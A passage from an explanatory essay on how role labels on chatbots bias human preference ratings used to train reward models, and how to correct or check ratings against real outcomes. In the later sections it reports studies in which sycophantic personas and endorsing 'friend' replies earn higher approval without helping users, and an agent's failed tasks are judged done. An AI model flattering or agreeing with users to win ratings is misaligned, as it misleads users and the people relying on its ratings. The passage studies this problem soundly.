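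The 780 comparisons also have to be independent, and comparisons by the same person aren't. If 20 annotators each make 39 comparisons, and the correlation between one annotator's choices is 0.05, the 780 comparisons provide only as much information as about 270 independent ones. The developer would learn more by adding annotators than by giving the same 20 more comparisons.

### Correcting data that already exist

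A developer who already has labelled ratings can try to remove the label's effect statistically. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) used this approach for answer length in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. In AlpacaEval, an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model, and the judge favours long answers. Dubois and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts the judge's choice from the models, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, then used it to predict the choice if the two answers were equally long.

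To test the correction, they asked the baseline model to be either brief or detailed. Its original win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while the corrected rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also raised the correlation between the model ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98.

Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, applied the same idea to human votes. They added length and formatting, such as headers and lists, to the Bradley–Terry model. GPT-4o-mini then fell in the ranking and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Length had the largest effect of the features they tested. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extends the method to emojis and emotional tone, which are closer to what a persona changes.

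For role labels, the formula needs a term for the label and another for each feature whose importance the label might change. With warmth as the feature, it becomes

P(A preferred to B) = σ[(q_A − q_B) + b(T_A − T_B) + w(f_A − f_B) + v(T_A f_A − T_B f_B)]

T is 1 for an answer labelled "tutor" and 0 for one labelled "companion", f is the answer's warmth, and q is the value of everything else in the answer. b is the advantage the tutor label gives any answer, w is the weight of warmth under the companion label, and v is the change in that weight under the tutor label. After fitting the formula, the developer removes the b term by setting T to the same value for both answers, then recalculates the probabilities.

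The result depends on which label the developer chooses as the reference. Suppose answer A is one unit warmer than answer B and otherwise identical, with w = 0.8 and v = −0.6. With "companion" as the reference, the weight of warmth is w = 0.8 and A wins 69% of the time. With "tutor", the weight is w + v = 0.2 and A wins 55% of the time. If this difference reflects role fit, the developer should use the label of the chatbot they are training. If it reflects bias, neither figure is neutral, and some ratings collected without a label would give a better reference.

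The correction also needs similar answers under both labels. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) similarly notes that AlpacaEval's length correction can go wrong if a model never writes both long and short answers. If the tutor chatbot wrote every answer labelled "tutor" and the companion chatbot wrote all the others, the regression can't separate the effect of the label from the effect of the writing. The developer would have to collect at least some ratings with the labels swapped.

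Even with enough overlap, researchers can mistake an unrecorded difference for a label effect. For example, the tutor may have received harder questions. Li and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their analysis, since longer answers may really be better. Assigning labels at random avoids this problem, but researchers have to do it before they collect the ratings.

For the formula to work, the developer must also have measured the right features, and their effects must add up in this way for every kind of prompt. In August 2025, LMArena reported that style affected votes on AI search differently from votes on ordinary chat, and stopped applying style control to the search ranking by default while it investigated. Similarly, a label effect estimated from homework questions may not apply to questions about bereavement.

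Researchers have tested blinding and regression on real preference votes, but not with role labels. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) collected 12,190 blind votes from Arena's visitors. Li and colleagues' regression has no label term because Arena's voters see no label. Haverals and Martin varied the labels in forced choices, but their participants judged literary style, not a chatbot's usefulness.

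### Separate scores and matched training pairs

A single score for helpfulness mixes several judgements that a label may affect differently. A developer could instead ask raters to score separately whether the answer is correct, whether it does what the role requires and how much they like it. A label should change the score for role fit and may reasonably change the score for liking, but a change in the correctness score is a sign of bias.

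Asking raters separate questions doesn't guarantee that they judge each quality separately. In Ruben and colleagues' experiment, the physician label raised all five ratings, from empathy to quality, which may be a halo effect. Beckmann, Link and Bachl found somewhat more separation in *ChatGPT, is the influenza vaccination useful?* They had 294 German residents rate unlabelled arguments for flu vaccination, written by medical experts or ChatGPT, for strength and correctness on separate scales. The experts' arguments scored higher on both, but the source accounted for more of the variation in strength (a partial eta squared of 0.21) than in correctness (0.09).

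Raters could score correctness before they learn the chatbot's role, so that the label can't affect that score. They would then see the label and score role fit and liking. The correctness score might still influence the later ones, but the developer could avoid that by giving the later questions to different raters. Either way, the developer, rather than each rater, has to decide how much each score counts towards the reward.

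Another option is to change the reward model's training. The developer can give it the same answer twice, once labelled "tutor" and once labelled "companion", and record the comparison as a tie. If d is the difference between the two scores, the penalty for the pair is

−½ ln σ(d) − ½ ln σ(−d)

This is 0.69 when the scores are equal and 0.81 when they differ by 1, so training pushes the scores together. These pairs have the opposite purpose to Pitis and colleagues' examples, which teach a reward model to change its preference when the context changes.

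If the developer applied the ties to an overall score, the score would also stop reflecting role fit, because the reply that gives the child the answer 7/8 would have to earn the same reward from a tutor as from a companion. The developer could avoid this by using the ties only for a correctness score, or only for prompts that state what the user needs.

The ties can work only if the reward model receives the label as an input. Otherwise the two copies are identical inputs, and the model learns nothing from them. The ties also can't undo a bias the model has already learned about the writing itself, such as rewarding the formality of "nurse" answers, because both copies of an answer are equally formal.

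## Checking ratings against actual usefulness

Even after a developer removes every trace of a role label, ratings are still opinions, which can be wrong for reasons unrelated to labels. Actual usefulness is how much an answer helps the user with their task. To measure it, the developer needs other evidence, such as whether a child the chatbot is tutoring can do the next sum alone.

*A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well preferences predict usefulness. Language models wrote two step-by-step plans for each of 300 maths and trivia questions. The 126 participants chose the plan they thought would help them more, then received one of the two at random, and the researchers recorded their accuracy and time. The plan most people preferred was also the more useful for 52% of the maths questions and 56% of the trivia questions, where guessing would give 50%.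 Six reward models picked the more useful plan between 51% and 60% of the time.

For a trivia question about the director Andrew Stanton, one plan was to find his "major films" and the other was to find his "biggest box office hit". People preferred the second plan, but only 67% of those who followed it answered correctly, compared with 100% of those who followed the first. Several people using the second plan ended up on the wrong page because they searched for the biggest hit.

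The percentages probably understate how well people can tell which plans help them. Only about seven people followed each plan, so a plan sometimes counted as the more useful one by chance, and even a perfect judge would have scored below 100%. But participants were also about as fast and accurate with plans they had rejected as with plans they had chosen. That comparison pools all the attempts, so it doesn't depend on deciding which plan was more useful for each question.

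Ratings can still partly reflect usefulness. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark for advice from language models, lay readers' helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.42 with the researchers' scores for how well each response served the user's goal.

Ratings may also improve when raters see the result of an answer. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests AI agents that operate a computer for a user, with language models playing the users. Simulated users who saw only Kimi K3's final reply and the open tabs judged 62% of its failed tasks to be done. This fell to 28% when they also saw what had changed on the website, though that check covered only some of the tasks. Real people may judge differently, but preference annotators usually see only the reply.

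### Outcomes for different tasks

The right outcome depends on what the chatbot is for:

| Task | Possible outcome measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Maths tutoring | New sums solved without help, on the same day and a week later | The pupil may get other help during the week |
| Health advice | Whether the user makes the decision that clinicians consider correct | The user may have known the answer already |
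| Programming | Tests passed and time taken | Tests can miss code that is hard to maintain |
| Feedback on writing | Quality of the final draft, from graders who don't know which chatbot helped | Graders may share the raters' tastes |
| Emotional support | Behaviour coded by trained raters, and the user's later wellbeing | Coded behaviour is not itself a benefit |

One outcome measure is rarely enough to show whether a reply was useful. A child who copies the answer 7/8 from a chatbot finishes quickly, so the reply would look successful on time taken alone, even if the child can't add fractions the following week.

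Some outcomes are easy to record but are poor measures of usefulness. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, point out that AI can add lines of code without getting more work done, because the same program can be written more wordily. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), 82.3% of the programmers surveyed said AI tools had made them more productive. Logs showed that the number of characters AI users typed grew by 587 a month, compared with 75 for non-users. The two measures agree, but neither establishes that the programmers got more done, and the study did not assign the tools at random.

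People can also rate a chatbot more highly without getting better results from it. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini one of three personas or none. An "objective" persona put accuracy before agreement, and two sycophantic personas agreed with the user to different degrees. In policy discussions with 200 people, the objective persona scored 3.66 out of 5 for respect and the most sycophantic one scored 4.47. Another 198 people used the same four versions for feedback on their emails. After adjustment for the quality of the first drafts, the final emails' average scores differed across the versions by less than 0.05 on a 0-to-5 scale, which could easily be due to chance.

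Naveed and Fain can't show that the objective persona was just as helpful to the people who disliked it, because the ratings and the emails came from different people doing different tasks. An AI model also graded the emails. The personas changed what the chatbot wrote, so the gap in respect is not a label effect.

### What raters missed in friendly replies

When outcomes take weeks to appear, researchers can have trained people record what a response does. Chi and colleagues coded three kinds of behaviour in GPT-5.6's replies to distressed Reddit users. Soothing comforts the user, reframing offers another way to see the situation, and endorsing agrees with the user's view of what happened or who is to blame, as in their example "They clearly don't respect you". Two AI judges coded nearly 9,000 replies, and two annotators from a professional counselling programme independently coded 60 as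 a check.

Both personas made the replies more soothing. Compared with the version with no persona, the friend endorsed more and reframed less (−0.08 standard deviations), while the therapist endorsed less and reframed more (+0.22). The friend's replies were 13 percentage points more likely than the therapist's to treat the user's guesses about motives or outcomes as fact.

Lay raters nevertheless scored the three versions almost equally for helpfulness, and Chi and colleagues could rule out a gap of half a point between the friend and the therapist. Of the 30 instances of endorsing that both trained annotators had identified, a majority of lay raters noticed only 18 (60%, with a margin of error from 42% to 75%), compared with 86% of the soothing.

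The raters saw no labels, so these results show that they were insensitive to a difference in behaviour, not that labels affected their ratings. The missed endorsements are better evidence of this insensitivity than the similar helpfulness scores, which could have occurred even if raters had noticed every endorsement. Across all replies, the friend and the therapist differed by only 0.31 standard deviations in endorsing. If one standard deviation more of endorsing lowered helpfulness scores by 0.3 standard deviations, the personas' scores would differ by only about 0.09 standard deviations, too little for a study with 94 raters to detect reliably.

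The coding has limits too. The trained annotators agreed only moderately on what counted as endorsing (kappa of 0.40), and endorsing can be appropriate when someone really has been treated unfairly. Chi and colleagues did not measure whether the replies left people better or worse off.

### Believing that an AI is helping

Sham-AI experiments test whether a description can change what people achieve. Researchers tell participants that an AI is helping them when it isn't, much like giving them a placebo. The experiments vary whether people believe they have an AI's help, not what role a chatbot has.

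von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, had 28 students click on targets with an ordinary computer mouse. Each student did the task once with no claim of AI support, once with "predictive AI" that supposedly corrected the cursor, and once with AI that supposedly responded to signals from the body. The researchers measured throughput, which combines speed and accuracy. In its basic form, the formula is

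throughput = log₂(2D / W) / time

D is the distance to the target and W is its width. Hitting a target 1 cm wide from 16 cm away in 0.9 seconds gives 5 / 0.9, or about 5.6 bits per second. The average results were:

| Measure | No AI claimed | "Predictive AI" | "Body-signal AI" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Expected performance (1–7) | 3.61 | 5.57 | 5.64 |
| Throughput (bits per second) | 5.54 | 5.57 | 5.60 |
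| Missed clicks | 9.0% | 8.2% | 9.0% |
| Usability, after use (0–100) | 83.2 | 82.7 | 73.3 |

Only expected performance clearly differed. The low usability score for the body-signal version might be a contrast effect, but it might also reflect the students having to keep one hand on a fake sensor. The difference was also not statistically significant in the better-suited test (p = 0.10). In interviews, students called the predictive mouse "smoother" and "faster". A developer relying on those comments would have concluded that the software worked.

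Other sham-AI experiments have had different results. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, told people an adaptive AI was helping them solve word puzzles. Their expectations of their own performance rose and stayed higher afterwards. People with higher expectations solved more puzzles, but according to von Felten and colleagues, the sham AI did not improve measured performance. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (2023), by contrast, participants performed better and responded faster with a sham AI, even when the researchers told them to expect it to do badly.

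If a chatbot's description can improve users' performance, a role label might make the same answer more useful. A child who thinks a reply comes from a tutor may read it more carefully and learn more from it. A higher rating would then reflect a real benefit, so researchers have to measure outcomes under each label rather than assume the same text is always equally useful.

### Feeling faster and being faster

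People can also misjudge help they have received. In the 2025 trial by Becker and colleagues, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or banned AI tools for each task. The programmers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and after the study they estimated that it had reduced it by 20%, but it had increased their time by 19%.

Later data have changed the estimates of how AI affects programmers' speed. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second study, which began in August 2025. METR (2026), the research group behind both studies, estimates that AI reduced working time by 18% for ten of the original programmers, with a range from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For 47 new recruits, it estimates a 4% reduction, with a range from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

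METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because some programmers refused to take part rather than work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason. The 19% slowdown is therefore out of date as a measure of what AI can do, but it is still good evidence that people can finish a piece of work and be wrong about whether a tool sped them up.

Self-reports still show large gains. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers early in 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times depending on the question. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value, possibly because they knew about the earlier mismatch. The survey didn't measure output, so it couldn't check anyone's estimate.

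People can make a similar error about simple tasks. In Yu, Cheng and colleagues' *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people predicted that a chatbot would save them an average of 55.7 seconds on tasks such as adding two numbers or naming Olympic medallists. When other participants did the tasks, the chatbot saved them 7.5 seconds, a difference that could be due to chance. On the easier versions it slowed them down by 10 seconds, partly because writing a prompt took time.

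The error doesn't always favour AI. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) describes a study at one company in which programmers underestimated how much GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, had helped them. Perception and measurement can also agree. In *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026), a randomised trial, AI tools cut task time by 20% among people who completed the tasks, and ratings of how easy the tasks were rose by 16%.

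None of these studies varied a chatbot's role either. They compare AI with no AI, whereas a preference annotator compares two answers. Someone who overestimates both answers by the same amount will still choose the better one. The productivity studies therefore give more reason to doubt absolute ratings than pairwise comparisons. Balepur and colleagues' results are more relevant to pairwise comparisons.

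### Recording the rating and the result together

To find out whether a role label makes ratings more or less accurate, researchers would have to randomise the label, keep the answers fixed, and record both the rating and the outcome. Chen and colleagues' second study came close to this design, but its videos described language models in general instead of giving Theta a role.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) is a useful template for measuring outcomes. In this pilot, METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make the same program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight. A study of role labels could keep the fixed task and randomise the label instead of the model.

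Researchers can add an outcome measure to a crossed design. Suppose several hundred pupils have all wrongly added 3/4 and 1/8 to get 4/12. The researchers write one reply that explains the method and gives the answer, 7/8, and another that only gives a hint. Each pupil receives one reply at random, labelled either "study tutor" or "companion". The pupil rates the reply's helpfulness, then does ten new sums without help and ten more a week later.

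If the tutor label raises ratings by half a point but leaves the pupils' later scores unchanged, the extra half point doesn't reflect better learning. If both rise, the label has helped the pupils, perhaps by making them pay attention. If only the scores rise, the ratings don't reflect the benefit.

The pupils' ratings are not preference data, though, so the researchers also need paid annotators. These would compare the two replies without doing the sums. One group would see "study tutor" on both replies, another "companion" on both, and a third no label. The researchers would then calculate, for each group,

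accuracy of preferences = share of choices that favour the reply that taught pupils more

Suppose the hint taught more, and annotators choose it 55% of the time without a label, 70% with "study tutor" and 45% with "companion". The tutor label would then have improved the preference data, and hiding it from annotators would have removed useful information. A real study would need many mistakes and pairs of replies, because annotators who just like hints would look accurate on this pair.

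Detecting an effect on outcomes usually takes more participants than detecting one on ratings. If the standard deviation of the ratings is 1.5 points, about 140 pupils per label would give an 80% chance of detecting a half-point effect. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of pupils who pass a later test would take about 390 per label. With only 140, the researchers could easily find an effect on ratings, miss a real effect on learning and wrongly conclude that the label had only biased the ratings. They should decide in advance how small a difference in learning would be negligible, then test whether the true difference is smaller than that, as Chi and colleagues did for helpfulness.

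Asking pupils for a second rating after they do the sums would show whether experience corrects the first one. The main limitation of fixed replies is that pupils can't ask follow-up questions. If they could, the label might change what they asked, and the conversations would then differ.

### When comfort is part of the benefit

This approach seems less suitable for a companion chatbot. Someone who talks to a chatbot after a bereavement may only want to feel less alone that evening. If the same words comfort them more when the chatbot is labelled a "friend", the extra comfort is real, and it would be odd to call their higher rating a mistake.

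That is a good reason to take users' own ratings seriously, but it applies less well to annotators. An annotator who reads a stranger's message is predicting what would comfort the stranger, not being comforted themselves, and a label can make that prediction worse.

Users of a companion chatbot may also care about more than comfort in the moment. Naveed and Fain cite work by Cheng and colleagues in which sycophantic AI made people in personal conflicts more confident that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. A reply agreeing that a friend behaved badly could feel supportive at first but contribute to the end of the friendship.

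Researchers can measure some of these later effects. Chi and colleagues cite a two-week randomised trial of Woebot, a chatbot that delivers cognitive behavioural therapy, in which Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile found reductions in self-reported symptoms of depression. Researchers studying role labels could ask participants about mood and loneliness after two weeks and again after several months, and could record whether they had contacted the friend they had argued with. The answers about mood would still be self-reports, which a label could also affect, but they would concern the person's life rather than the quality of a reply.

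A developer who measures wellbeing still has to decide how much each result should count. If the "friend" label increased comfort and had no later effect, the comfort would still be worth having. If it increased comfort but left people lonelier three months later, the developer would have to weigh one against the other, and users might reasonably disagree with the decision.
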